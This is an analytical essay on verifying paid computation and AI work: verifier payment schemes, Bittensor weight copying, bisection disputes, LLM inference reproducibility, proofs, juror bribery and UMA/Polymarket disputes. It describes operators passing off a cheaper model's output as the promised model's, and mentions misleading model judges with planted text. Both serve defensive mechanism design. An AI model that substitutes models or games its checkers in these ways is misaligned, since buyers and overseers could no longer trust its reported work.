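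In *It Takes Two*, Zhao and colleagues design payments under which careful checking earns more than any report made without looking. Their numerical example again concerns the stages of a training run. Half of the stages carry one of two harmless planted marks, called flags, which a verifier can notice only by rerunning the stage. Each verifier should rerun a random half of the stages, and will therefore find half of the flags. The system pays verifier A according to this table, in units of the cost of running one stage:

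| A's report | B reports no flag | B reports flag 1 | B reports flag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | +2.10 | −7.16 | −7.16 |
| Flag 1 | −1.54 | +6.47 | −4.46 |
| Flag 2 | −1.54 | −4.46 | +6.47 |

Suppose B is honest. B then reports no flag on three quarters of stages. If A does no work and always reports "no flag", A's average payment is

¾ × 2.10 − ¼ × 7.16 = −0.22.

If A follows the rules and finds no flag, there is less likely to be one, so the chance that B also finds none rises to five sixths. A's average payment becomes

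⅚ × 2.10 − ⅙ × 7.16 = 0.55.

A's average cost in such cases is 0.33, which leaves a profit of 0.22. If A finds flag 1, there is a 50% chance that B found it too, so A receives 2.47 on average. Subtracting the cost of two units of computing leaves a profit of 0.47. If A guesses "flag 1" without looking, it loses 0.90.

The payments work because A learns something about what B will report by checking a stage. The full table has another row and column for reports of cheating, and honest checking remains the best choice as long as fewer than 4.5% of stages involve cheating, even if none do. But with no cheating and no flags, every honest report would be the same, and a verifier could match it without checking.

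Collusion is the main weakness. If A and B agree to report "flag 1" every time, each receives 6.47 per stage for no work, while honest verifiers make an average profit of 0.28. Drawing verifiers from a large pool makes such agreements harder, because colluders are mostly scored against strangers. But with the payments in this example, Zhao and colleagues' mathematical guarantee holds only if no more than about 1.4% of the other verifiers are colluding or malicious.

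Colluders can also pool their observations. Zhao and colleagues show that under a scoring rule that favours agreement, such a group does at least as well if everyone submits the same report, so only one member has to look. They regard this as fairly harmless because somebody has still done the check. A single check is less reassuring when one verifier in five misses a given error, because the buyer believes it has several independent opinions when it has only one.

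### What happened to Truebit

On 8 January 2026, attackers exploited an ordinary software bug in the deployed Truebit network and took about 8,535 ether, worth about $26.6 million, according to The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026). The faulty program sold Truebit's own token, TRU, and had been running for about five years. CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis* explains that the program did not check for overflow, where a number grows too large for its storage space and wraps round to a small one. The attackers used this to create tokens for nothing and exchange them for ether.

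TRU fell from about 16 cents to less than a hundredth of a cent, so any reward or stake held in it became practically worthless. CPO Magazine's *$26 Million Stolen in Truebit Crypto Hack* reports almost no trading in the token since.

The bug was in the sale of tokens, not in the checking of computations, so the theft is not evidence against planted errors. Truebit's history offers little evidence for them either, because The Block and CertiK do not report how many computations the network had checked. But that history suggests that a large reward for finding an error may not bring quick results. The faulty program was in use for about five years, and by the end anyone willing to steal could have made $26 million from it.

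### Copied scores on Bittensor

Bittensor has tested paid checking on a much larger scale. It is a network of separate markets, called subnets, for AI services such as generating text or predicting protein structures. In each subnet, miners do the work and validators score it. The network pays both in newly created tokens called TAO. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), 128 subnets were active in March 2026, and all TAO was worth about $3.4 billion. Validators and miners each receive 41% of a subnet's new tokens, and the subnet's owner gets the remaining 18%.

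Bittensor has no independent record of how good each miner is. It combines the validators' scores into a median weighted by stake, and validators earn more the closer their scores are to it. These scores were public as soon as validators submitted them, until Bittensor introduced a way to hide them. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes how many large validators calculated the median from other validators' scores and submitted it as their own.

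Copying could pay better than honest work. Suppose three honest validators with equal stakes score a miner 60, 70 and 80. A copier submits 70 and matches the median, while the honest validators who submitted 60 and 80 lose part of their reward for disagreeing. New validators had another reason to copy. Taostats' *Weight Copying* explains that some miners ignore validators with little stake, and that a validator needs good returns to attract more stake.

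Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed daily records of 121,567 accounts in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. Within subnets, validators' rewards had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with their stakes, but only about 0.50 with their agreement with the consensus. They conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality.

These correlations are weak evidence for that conclusion. Rewards are meant to be proportional to stake, so a validator with twice the stake should earn about twice as much for the same scores. Agreement with the consensus is also a poor measure of quality, since validators who copy the consensus agree with it most closely. Lui and Sun's figures on concentration are more worrying. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held 90% of the stake, so a few owners could largely determine the scores that everyone else was paid to match. Bittensor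 changed how it values subnets just after this period, and the figures may have changed since.

The main countermeasure to copying is to hide scores until they are out of date. Opentensor, the organisation behind Bittensor, simulated this with past data from 30 subnets in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024). It added an artificial validator that held 5% of the stake and always copied the latest visible consensus. Hiding the scores for up to about a day pushed the copier's return per token below the median validator's on 20 subnets, and 1.2 hours was enough on five of these. None of the simulated delays worked on the remaining ten.

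Copying was still worthwhile when it earned less than the median. A copier could instead close down and lend its stake to an honest validator, but that validator would by default keep 18% of the return. Copying is therefore the better choice if it earns more than 82% of the median, and it did so on all 30 subnets. Copiers also save money by not evaluating miners, which this comparison leaves out.

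Bittensor has since made it harder to get around the hiding of scores. In earlier versions, validators had to reveal their own scores and could withhold any that turned out to be far from the consensus. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates a version with encrypted scores to December 2024. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* says the current version decrypts scores automatically on schedule. As of 3 August 2026, it was still off by default, and each subnet's owner had to turn it on. Owners also have to protect new miners from removal for longer, because a miner might otherwise lose its place before its first scores become visible.

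Hidden scores deter copying only if the ranking of miners changes while the scores are hidden. If it does not, the old scores are still accurate, and Bittensor says "nothing can prevent weight copying". It advises owners to demand continual improvement from miners, and offers another setting that can help remove copiers where rankings change only about once a week. Opentensor's paper also proposed peer prediction for work whose quality nobody can measure directly, and left planted tests for future research.

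There is little independent evidence on how common copying is now. In TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*, a company that manages people's stakes says the gap in returns between copiers and other validators has become "negligible", but the company has an interest in reassuring its customers. Even if it is right, a copier that earns the same return as an honest validator keeps more of it, because it doesn't pay for any checking.

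## Which disputes can be settled by running the computation again?

A referee can settle a dispute about a fixed calculation by running the calculation again, without the vote that a dispute about a Bittensor score needs. But if the referee is a blockchain, many computers have to repeat every step, so rerunning a long job would cost far too much.

### Halving the dispute

Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum worked out how a referee with very little computing power can settle such a dispute, and Teutsch and Reitwießner built TrueBit's dispute procedure along the same lines. Suppose an operator and a challenger agree on the input to a computation of a million steps but disagree about the result:

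1. The operator posts a fingerprint of the computer's complete state after step 500,000.
2. The challenger compares it with the same point in its own run. If the fingerprints match, the two runs first diverge in the second half. If they differ, the runs diverge in the first half.
3. The parties repeat this on the disputed half, then on the disputed quarter, and so on.
4. When only one step remains, the parties agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The referee runs that step and rules against whoever got it wrong.

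Twenty halvings are enough for a million steps, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. A billion steps would take 30 halvings. The referee doesn't need the computer's whole memory, because the fingerprint lets the operator prove what a few memory cells contained without posting the rest.

A party that misses a deadline loses, so each reply needs a reasonable time limit. If each side has an hour per reply, 20 rounds can take 40 hours. TrueBit can shorten this by having the operator post several fingerprints per round. With 100, a million steps take three rounds. A similar procedure secures Arbitrum One, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, according to Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem*.

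*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies bisection to machine learning. A client gives the same job to several providers and gets the right result if at least one is honest, but may accept a wrong one if all are dishonest. Bisection doesn't give anyone a reason to check the work, so it still needs a way to pay verifiers.

### Why two honest runs can differ

Bisection assumes that two honest parties get identical results. With language models they often don't, for three reasons.

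Sampling is one reason two runs of the same model can produce different outputs. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token and usually picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. This difference is easy to remove by recording the number that starts the random sequence and reusing it, so that the second run makes the same picks.

Rounding is harder to control. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI models, split long sums among many small units, and different chips split them differently.

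The third reason is batching. A server handles several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. The same prompt may then produce different text at busy and quiet times.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's scores differed by only about one part in ten million between two generations of Nvidia GPU. Usually the text stays the same. But if "two" and "three" are almost tied as the next word in a contract summary, that difference can decide which one the model writes, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word. Even if the text is the same, the fingerprints of two honest runs will differ, so an honest party would lose the dispute.

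### Exact repetition or a tolerance

EigenAI removes differences between runs by requiring the operator and the verifiers to use the same type of GPU and the same software, which adds numbers in a fixed order. In a dispute, a panel of verifiers reruns the job inside secure hardware, so nobody has to read a confidential contract to check how the model processed it. Each member then votes on whether the new output matches the original byte for byte.

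Alves and colleagues found no differences among 10,000 runs on Nvidia H100 GPUs. Answers took about 1.8% longer than with ordinary software. None of the H100 outputs exactly matched those from the older A100, so each type of GPU needs its own verifiers.

In principle, an exact comparison never rejects an honest run or accepts an altered output, but hardware faults can break the match. Alves and colleagues traced some early mismatches to faulty memory. The panel can also reach the wrong verdict, because a result stands only if two thirds of the panel confirm it. A dishonest group with slightly more than a third of the votes could therefore have an honest operator slashed.

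Arun and colleagues make results repeatable across different GPUs by forcing all of them to add numbers in the same order. As a result, large matrix multiplications took up to 30% longer, and a Llama model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) took about 60% longer to run.

The alternative is to accept small differences between runs. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) adapts bisection so that the challenger looks for the first part of the computation where the difference is too large to come from rounding. Narrowing the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, took 11 to 13 rounds. During the dispute, the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computing as one ordinary run of the model.

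The tolerance for differences between runs can come from theory or measurement. When it was set to the largest error that the rules of computer arithmetic allow, up to 2.4% of deliberate attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded. Limits based on differences measured across four types of GPU were 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models, and with them no attack succeeded and no honest run failed. But a panel with an honest majority has to apply these limits, and honest operators with a new type of GPU may exceed them until someone measures that GPU's differences.

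*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a tolerance to check finished answers. Writing an answer is slow because the model must finish each token before starting the next. A verifier who already has the answer can run all of it through the model in one pass, then compare the model's internal values with those the operator recorded. Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1% of the resources of the original run. In their timings, the verifier's pass took 33 milliseconds and the original run took 1,278, or about 2.6% as long. The verifier also avoids near-ties, because it reads the operator's words instead of generating its own.

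This shortcut lets an operator cheat by generating the answer with a cheap model and then running it once through the promised model, which produces genuine internal values for text it did not generate. The verifiers therefore also check whether the promised model would have generated the same words.

With the thresholds that Wang and colleagues chose, the check rejected 1.9% of honest runs and missed 0.15% of cheats. If 100 operators in 10,000 cheated, the check would catch nearly all of them but also reject about 188 honest ones, so almost two thirds of the rejections would be mistakes.

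Even so, these mistakes need not cost honest operators much money. If a cheaper model saves the operator $4 on a job and the marketplace checks one job in ten, a stake and fee totaling about $41 are enough to make substitution unprofitable. Wrongful rejections then cost an honest operator about 8 cents per job. VeriLLM also lets a rejected operator appeal to a larger panel, which helps if the first panel was dishonest but may not help if the operator's hardware rounds differently.

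All these reruns cover only the model's computation. An agent may also search the web or call other services, and the results can be different the next day. EigenAI does not yet have signed records of such calls, but Alves and colleagues plan to add them.

### Hardware and proofs

Secure hardware can remove the need for a rerun. Some processors have a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, and they can sign a statement of which program is running there. The buyer has to trust the chip's maker, and Yao and colleagues warn that attackers may still extract information from the sealed area indirectly. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Campoy and colleagues, 2025) cites a slowdown of up to a factor of two on ordinary processors, though that figure may not apply to GPUs. The paper adds that the signed statement can show that the promised model is in the sealed area without showing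 that the server used it to answer the buyer.

A full cryptographic proof lets the buyer confirm every step of the computation without repeating it or trusting anyone's hardware. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that producing such a proof typically costs at least 1,000 times as much as the computation itself, and Arun and colleagues say at least 10,000 times. Even at the lower figure, a proof for a contract review that uses $5 of computing would cost $5,000, as much as the unwanted third year of the contract.

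Anchuri and colleagues, some of whom work at the blockchain company Offchain Labs, propose a proof that checks only a small sample of the computation. The server posts a fingerprint of all the internal values from its run. The client then picks a random path through the network, from the output back to the input. At each layer along the path, the server reveals the values that feed into one point, and the client recalculates the value at that point using the promised model's parameters. If the server ran a different model, the recalculated values should not match the server's.

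In a comparison on Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, the full-proof system zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. The sampled version took 5.8 milliseconds to post the fingerprint and 12.44 milliseconds to check, but its proof was larger, at 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB.

The sampled proof gives a much weaker guarantee. It reliably distinguished Llama-2-7B from a further-trained version, and 3.5 million sampled paths exposed every attempt to forge the model's internal values. But a server that alters one value in a layer of 4,096 has at least a 4,095 in 4,096 chance of escaping detection when one random path is checked. Checking 100 paths would raise the chance of detection only to about 2.4%, and could require 340 MB of data. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks may exist.

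| Method | Extra cost | Delay | What the buyer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun (EigenAI) | 1.8% more time per answer, plus full reruns in a dispute | Challenge window | Holders of two thirds of the verifiers' stake, and secure hardware |
| Bisection with a tolerance (TAO) | 0.3% more time per answer, plus 0.39 to 1.24 runs for the challenger in a dispute | Challenge window | That somebody checks, and sometimes a panel's majority |
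| One-pass check (VeriLLM) | 1% to 3% of a run for each verifier | 1 to 3 seconds to penalise a cheat in tests | The majority of all verifiers |
| Secure hardware | Up to double the running time on ordinary processors | No wait for a check | The chip's maker |
| Full proof (zkLLM) | 388 seconds of computing | About 6.5 minutes | The mathematics and the software |
| Sampled proof | About 6 milliseconds of computing and 3.4 MB of data | About 20 milliseconds | That a substitute model leaves visible differences |

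For a buyer mainly worried about being given a cheaper model, the one-pass check and the sampled proof are the best value. But the timings for TAO, VeriLLM and both kinds of proof come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, and a contract review may need a much larger one. Reruns also require verifiers to have the model. A developer that keeps its model secret would have to give approved verifiers access, rely on secure hardware or pay for full proofs.

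### A faithful run of a wrong review

In the $10 contract review, the promised model may itself overlook the third year. If a lawyer at the firm notices within 48 hours and disputes the summary, EigenAI's panel reruns the model, gets the same wrong summary and rules for the operator. Every other method in the table would also confirm that the promised model produced the summary. The operator gets its stake back, and the firm loses its deposit even though it was right about the contract.

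Checking the computation can still prevent many errors. If the operator promised a second pass over the schedules, a rerun can show that the operator skipped it. In the earlier example, 20% of hasty reviews were wrong but only 2% of careful ones. With $5,000 at stake, making the operator do the careful review cuts the average loss from $1,000 to $100. A rerun can't find the errors that remain, and the buyer has to know enough to ask for the second pass.

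Comparing answers from several operators has the same limitation. Yuan and colleagues asked three models 20 factual questions, 25 times each, and represented each answer as a point in 1,536 dimensions. They report that the distance between different models' average answers was 32 to 65 times the scatter within one model. This ratio exaggerates the gap because the distance combines all the dimensions, while the scatter is an average per dimension. When both are measured on the same scale, the ratio is about 0.8 to 1.7. Averages over 25 answers may still reveal a substitute model, but a single answer often won't. If most operators' models overlooked the renewal schedule, the operator whose model found it would appear to be cheating.

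### Where a rerun settles correctness

For some jobs, such as multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), the buyer's request specifies the computation completely, so a faithful run gives the correct output. If each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the standard method takes a billion multiplications, but Teutsch and Reitwießner show how a referee can settle a dispute by checking one multiplication and one addition. The challenger names one wrong entry in the answer and posts the 1,000 running totals that lead to a different value. The operator must then find a mistake in those totals, and the referee checks that step.

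A rerun settles a dispute about the arithmetic of a sales forecast, but it repeats any wrong assumption about growth. For a formal proof, the referee can rerun the proof checker, and the parties can bisect that run if it is too long.

The referee can establish whether code passes a test suite by rerunning it, provided the buyer and the operator fixed the tests and the software versions in advance. The tests must also not depend on anything that changes between runs, such as the current time or a live website. A rerun will not reveal faults that the tests do not cover, such as a billing program that fails on 29 February.

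A marketplace can narrow this gap by letting challengers submit new test cases after delivery. If the program crashes on 29 February, the referee can reproduce the crash, and few buyers would call the program correct. But suppose a customer buys a yearly subscription on 29 February, the program renews it on 28 February the next year, and the challenger says the date should be 1 March. If the specification doesn't cover this case, running the program again will give the same date without showing whether it's the right one.

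## Who decides when correctness is a matter of judgement?

Somebody has to decide whether a yearly subscription bought on 29 February renews on 28 February or 1 March. A marketplace could leave this to its own staff, as the prediction exchange Kalshi does for the events its customers bet on. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the staff then have to handle every case themselves. Designers who don't want to rely on one firm usually have jurors vote and stake money on their votes.

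### Paying jurors to agree

Kleros is a dispute service on the Ethereum blockchain. *Accord* (2026), a proposal for a similar service on Solana, describes how Kleros works. People stake Kleros's token, and a program draws jurors from them at random, favouring those with larger stakes. The jurors submit sealed votes and reveal them later. Those who voted for the winning answer receive the fees, along with the stakes of those who did not.

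Suppose three jurors have to decide whether the $10 contract review is wrong, and each has $10 at risk. Every juror on the winning side gets $5 plus an equal share of any forfeited stake:

| How the other two vote | Juror votes "wrong" | Juror votes "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Both "wrong" | +$5 | −$10 |
| One each way | +$10 | +$10 |
| Both "correct" | −$10 | +$5 |

These payments are the same whether or not the contract renews for a third year. Suppose a juror has found the renewal schedule but thinks each other juror has only a 30% chance of finding it and voting "wrong". On average, an honest vote loses this juror 25 cents, while a vote for "correct" earns $5.75.

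The argument for the scheme is that strangers can agree on the truth more easily than on anything else. People who cannot communicate often settle on an option that stands out, which economists call a Schelling point. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) gives the example of players who must all pick the same square and choose the black one. Voting honestly is profitable if every juror expects the others to read the contract and vote honestly, but if they all expect the others to skim it, the profitable vote is whatever a skimmer would conclude.

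Jurors, like verifiers, can skip the work. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) observes that a flat fee gives jurors who don't care who wins no reason to read the evidence, and paying them to agree with the majority helps only when the majority is hard to guess. Suppose a juror gains $5 for voting with the majority and loses $10 for voting against it, reading the contract costs $3, and the other jurors are honest. A careful juror then earns $2. If 90% of disputed reviews turn out to be correct, a juror who always votes "correct" without reading earns an average of 0.9 × $5 − 0.1 × $10 = $3.50.

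### A bribe that costs nothing when it works

Now suppose the operator knows its review is wrong and wants to save its stake. It publishes a smart contract that pays $16 to any juror who votes "correct" and ends up in the minority. The payments become:

| How the other two vote | Juror votes "wrong" | Juror votes "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Both "wrong" | +$5 | −$10 + $16 = +$6 |
| One each way | +$10 | +$10 |
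| Both "correct" | −$10 | +$5 |

A vote for "correct" now pays at least as much as an honest vote, however the others vote. If all three jurors see this, they will all vote "correct", so nobody will be in the minority and the operator will pay nothing. The operator only has to lock up $16 to make the promise believable, because at most one juror can vote "correct" and be in the minority. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described this as the P + epsilon attack in 2015.

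One reply is to allow appeals. Each appeal in Kleros doubles the jury and adds one, so three jurors become 7, then 15, 31 and 63. *Accord* states that this makes the cost of bribery grow exponentially. That is true of ordinary bribes. With the conditional bribe, only the deposit grows, to $496 for 63 jurors, and the operator gets it back if the bribe works. Appeals are a better defence if the scheme pays the early jurors according to the final verdict. If an appeal then reversed the verdict of three bribed jurors who had all agreed, all three would be in the minority and the operator would owe $48. But the five juries together have 119 members, and paying them $5 each would cost $595. A firm might pay that to recover $5,000, but not a $10 fee.

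Sealed votes stop jurors from copying one another, but not the operator from bribing them, because jurors reveal their votes at the end and the operator can then see whom to pay. A permanently secret ballot would work better if jurors had no way to prove how they voted. The bribe also fails if enough jurors care more about honesty than about a few dollars, and a large jury drawn at random is less likely to have a majority who would take the money.

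### Most claims go unchallenged

The largest record of voting with stakes comes from Polymarket, where people bet on events, and UMA, the service that settles its contested questions. The usual procedure is:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, typically $750.
2. If nobody challenges the answer within a set period, it stands. A challenger has to put down an equal bond.
3. After a first challenge, the question normally starts again with a new proposal.
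4. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders, whose votes count in proportion to their staked tokens. An answer needs 65% to win.

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 159,447 proposals up to 30 November 2025 and 1,604 challenges, or about 1%. UMA has reported a similar rate, 1.67% of 22,000 claims. Many challenges were routine. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026, and 54% ended in "too early", meaning that somebody had proposed an answer before the question could be answered.

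The low dispute rate shows that the procedure takes little work, since 99% of proposals needed no vote. It is also some evidence that the answers were right, because anyone can look up who won a football match and traders who would lose money from a false answer have a reason to object. But the incentive is weak for small traders. Someone with $100 at stake who gets no share of the proposer's bond has to be 88% sure of winning before risking $750. The dispute rate also doesn't limit how many of the unchallenged answers could be wrong. A lack of challenges would be much weaker evidence for the confidential contract review, which few outsiders can check.

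### The minerals deal and the suit

In March 2025, traders had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed "Yes" as the answer, and UMA's voters confirmed that answer after it was challenged. *Accord* attributes the outcome to one actor with about 25% of the voting power.

That is far below the 65% needed to win, so other voters must have voted the same way. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, suggests that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when a large holder visibly backs the wrong answer. If everyone votes and 25% of the votes are certain to go to "Yes", then "Yes" needs 53% of the remaining votes to win, while "No" needs 87%. Voters who mainly want to avoid a penalty therefore have good reason to follow the large holder.

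The voters who confirmed "Yes" were also safe from punishment. UMA treats the winning vote as the correct answer and penalises only the losers, so a corrupt majority is never detected and slashing cannot deter it, however large the stake. UMA relies instead on the attackers' own tokens losing value after a corrupt verdict. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to the gain from a particular bet and compensates nobody. They compared the money bet on 3,029 challenged questions with the value of the voters' stakes. For 24 of them, an attacker could have gained more than the cost of the stake needed to control the vote, even if every token holder had voted.

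The other famous ruling of 2025 raised a different problem, and it may have been correct. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes how traders bet over $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some traders called a suit. Others replied that it was not a matching set and he wore no tie. UMA's voters chose "No". Angry traders blamed centralised control and subjective judgement, while UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation.

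Everyone had seen the photographs, so more evidence would not have helped. The dispute was about the meaning of "suit", and a large stake does not help voters decide that. It may even make them more anxious to guess how the others will vote.

### Who holds the votes

In 2025, *SoK* found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide any question. A 2026 Bloomberg analysis, reported in BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds*, found that nine wallets held half the voting power. In April 2026, UMA's voters settled about 230 contracts with a combined trading volume of over $1 billion.

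Some voters also bet on the questions they decide. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. These voters may still be honest, and may know more about the subject because they bet on it. But the argument for paying jurors to agree depends on them not caring who wins. Someone who would collect $10,000 from a "Yes" verdict may vote "Yes" even if it means a small penalty. UMA has responded to critics by citing rising voter numbers and lively debate, but neither removes the conflict of interest.

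### Changes to UMA and Polymarket

Polymarket's newer contracts let it restrict who may propose answers. In Nechepurenko's data, traders challenged 0.26% of proposals under the version with this feature and 2.6% under an earlier version. The restriction probably prevented some premature proposals, but the questions may also have been easier. The public record also does not show who was allowed to propose answers at each time.

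Polymarket also clarifies its rules while betting is open. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, most of them issued before anyone had proposed an answer. OpenZeppelin, a security firm that audited newer contracts for UMA and Polymarket, describes a permanent history of these clarifications. A clarification can settle what counts as a suit before anyone has to vote on it, but it also gives the platform power over bets already made. A buyer of AI work with the same power could change the specification after seeing the output and call the change a clarification.

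Disputes over wording continued in 2026. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports a disagreement over whether an interim US-Iran agreement counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. Another dispute, which The Defiant put at $85 million, concerned a Bitcoin sale that the company Strategy made before the deadline but disclosed afterwards. The final answer was "No", and traders sued Polymarket. In a lawsuit described in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that Polymarket's way of settling questions is open to manipulation.

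Reform has been slow. BitcoinWorld says that Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, has paused the governance changes it promised. Polymarket is testing a new system that can send different questions to different services, according to the AI-generated article *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026). Automatic data feeds could then settle bets on prices, but questions of judgement would still need a judge. On 6 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported another contested question, after traders challenged two "Yes" proposals.

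Liu and colleagues would keep the vote but let anyone who posts a bond appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer found the verdict wrong, the voters who backed it would lose their stakes, and the money would compensate traders. With a 65% threshold, voters would have to stake about $10.8 million to protect a question on which an attacker could gain $7 million.

In simulations based on past disputes, where checking a question cost each voter about $1, a reward of $120 or less attracted enough stake for 99% of the questions that the system could protect. Such small rewards were enough because one or a few large holders often have enough stake alone. The plan is cheap partly because of this concentration, which worries UMA's critics. It also depends heavily on the reviewer, and it leaves out questions like the one about the suit, because a reviewer cannot fairly punish voters when there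 is no single right answer.

### What Kleros has shown

Kleros draws a separate jury for each case, so a large token holder cannot vote on a case without being drawn. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* reports that Kleros had settled more than 1,000 disputes by early 2022. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) mentions disputes about escrow payments, insurance and entries in curated lists, and reports fewer than 50 cases for Aragon Court, a similar service.

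These numbers show that people will use such courts, but not that the jurors get the answers right. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* noted in 2020 that nobody had studied Kleros's error rate, so the claim that its jurors converge on the truth was still a conjecture.

### A model rules first

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a language model as the first judge. The markets are for questions that no later event will settle, such as which of two AI models is better at a given task. Traders bet on the answer and can submit evidence, such as a test question with its correct answer. Once enough evidence is in, the market picks a winner at random, with better odds for the model that answered more of the test questions correctly. The randomness limits how much any one trader can gain by withholding evidence.

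False or irrelevant evidence would corrupt the result, so somebody has to check each piece:

1. A language model accepts or rejects the evidence and gives its reasons.
2. Anyone in the market may then offer a stake for the right to challenge the ruling. An auction gives that right to the highest bidder.
3. The challenger writes a counter-argument.
4. The same model rules again, with its first ruling and the counter-argument in front of it.
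5. If the model changes its mind, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise the challenger loses the stake.

Hossain and colleagues rejected peer prediction because the peers might have bets of their own. They argue that traders in their design will challenge only when they know the model is wrong.

A challenger who is right still has to persuade the model that made the mistake. With a $50 stake and a $5 reward, a challenge is profitable on average only if the chance of a reversal is above 91%. A trader whose bets would gain $1,000 from a reversal would profit on average from challenging even a correct ruling if the chance of misleading the model were above 5%. The same model makes the final decision in this design, whereas the Operator protocol sends appeals to a new verifier. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a central point of failure, but expect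 better models to make fewer mistakes. They report no trial with real disputes.

### How well models judge

Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 Polymarket disputes that had reached a final answer. The models could search the web, with instructions to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model judged every dispute three times, and its majority answer counted:

| Model | Agreed with the final answer | Gave the same answer all three times |
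|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen Max | 89% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71% | 86% |

The middle column measures agreement with UMA, not accuracy, so a model that answered the minerals question correctly would have been marked wrong. The scores may also be too high, because a model told to ignore later information could still find a news report of the verdict. On the other hand, developers have since released much stronger models.

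A panel made by asking one model three times does not provide three separate opinions. Qwen Max disagreed with UMA on 28 disputes, but its three answers differed on only ten (last column), so it gave the same dissenting answer all three times on at least 18. If its runs had been independent, three dissenting answers would have been expected on fewer than one of the 259 disputes. Some of the 18 may be UMA's mistakes.

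This also makes it harder to decide which cases need a human. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) suggests letting models handle ordinary disputes and sending ambiguous ones to people. If a marketplace sent people only the disputes where Qwen Max contradicted itself, they would see ten cases and miss at least 18 where it consistently disagreed with UMA. Screening questions in advance did not work well either. Wen and colleagues asked models to predict from the rules alone which questions would lead to disputes, and the best model was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

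### Five judges with the same blind spot

Using different models should help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Wen and colleagues scored each model separately and did not report how often two of them failed on the same dispute.

Suppose each judge is wrong in 10% of cases. If five judges err independently, at least three of them are wrong together in only 0.86% of cases. Now suppose that half of each judge's errors come from cases that fool all five, such as a renewal clause hidden in a schedule that none of them reads properly. The majority is then wrong in those 5% of cases, plus a few where three judges happen to slip at once:

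| Panel | Wrong verdicts | Average loss with $5,000 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | $500 |
| Three independent judges | 2.8% | $140 |
| Five independent judges | 0.86% | $43 |
| Five judges who share half their errors | 5.1% | $256 |
| 101 judges who share half their errors | 5.0% | $250 |

The five judges with shared errors do worse than three independent ones, and expanding the panel to 101 barely helps. A unanimous verdict is also less reassuring than it seems, because all five judges agree when they make a shared error. The same applies to people, so token holders who follow one large voter, or who all read the same misleading article, add little to one another's opinions.

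### Tokens, experts or models

| | Token holders | Human experts | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Bonds of $750 a side on Polymarket, plus payments to voters | Often hundreds of dollars for one contract | From a few cents to about 20 cents for a task with web search |
| Speed | Typically about three to four days after a second challenge | Hours to weeks | Minutes |
| Expertise | Whatever the voters happen to know | The highest, if the parties choose well | Broad, with errors that may be hard to notice |
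| Main route to capture | Buying votes, or voting on one's own bets | Bribing the expert or picking a friendly one | Choosing the model and its instructions, or misleading it with planted text |

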